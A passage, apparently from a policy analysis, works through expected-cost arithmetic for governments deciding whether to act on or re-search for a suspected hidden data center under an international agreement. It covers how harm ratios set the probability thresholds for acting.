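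A slow second search can change these answers. Suppose half of its discoveries come too late to prevent the harm, but the government still pays for countermeasures. The expected cost of searching again then rises from 3.1 to 4.1 in the second row and from 8.4 to 11.7 in the third. The government that puts the probability of a hidden data center at 3.8% should now accept the remaining risk, and the one that puts it at 13% should act immediately, despite an 87% chance that the state is innocent.

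That last result depends on the ratio of 10 to 100. If leaving the agreement would restart a dangerous race and do 30 units of harm instead of 10, the threshold would be 30%, and none of the four governments should act on a null result alone. Officials usually argue about the probability, but estimates of the harm from acting and from not acting may be even less certain. A government that writes down its threshold before the search will at least know which results could change its decision and whether another search is worth paying for.
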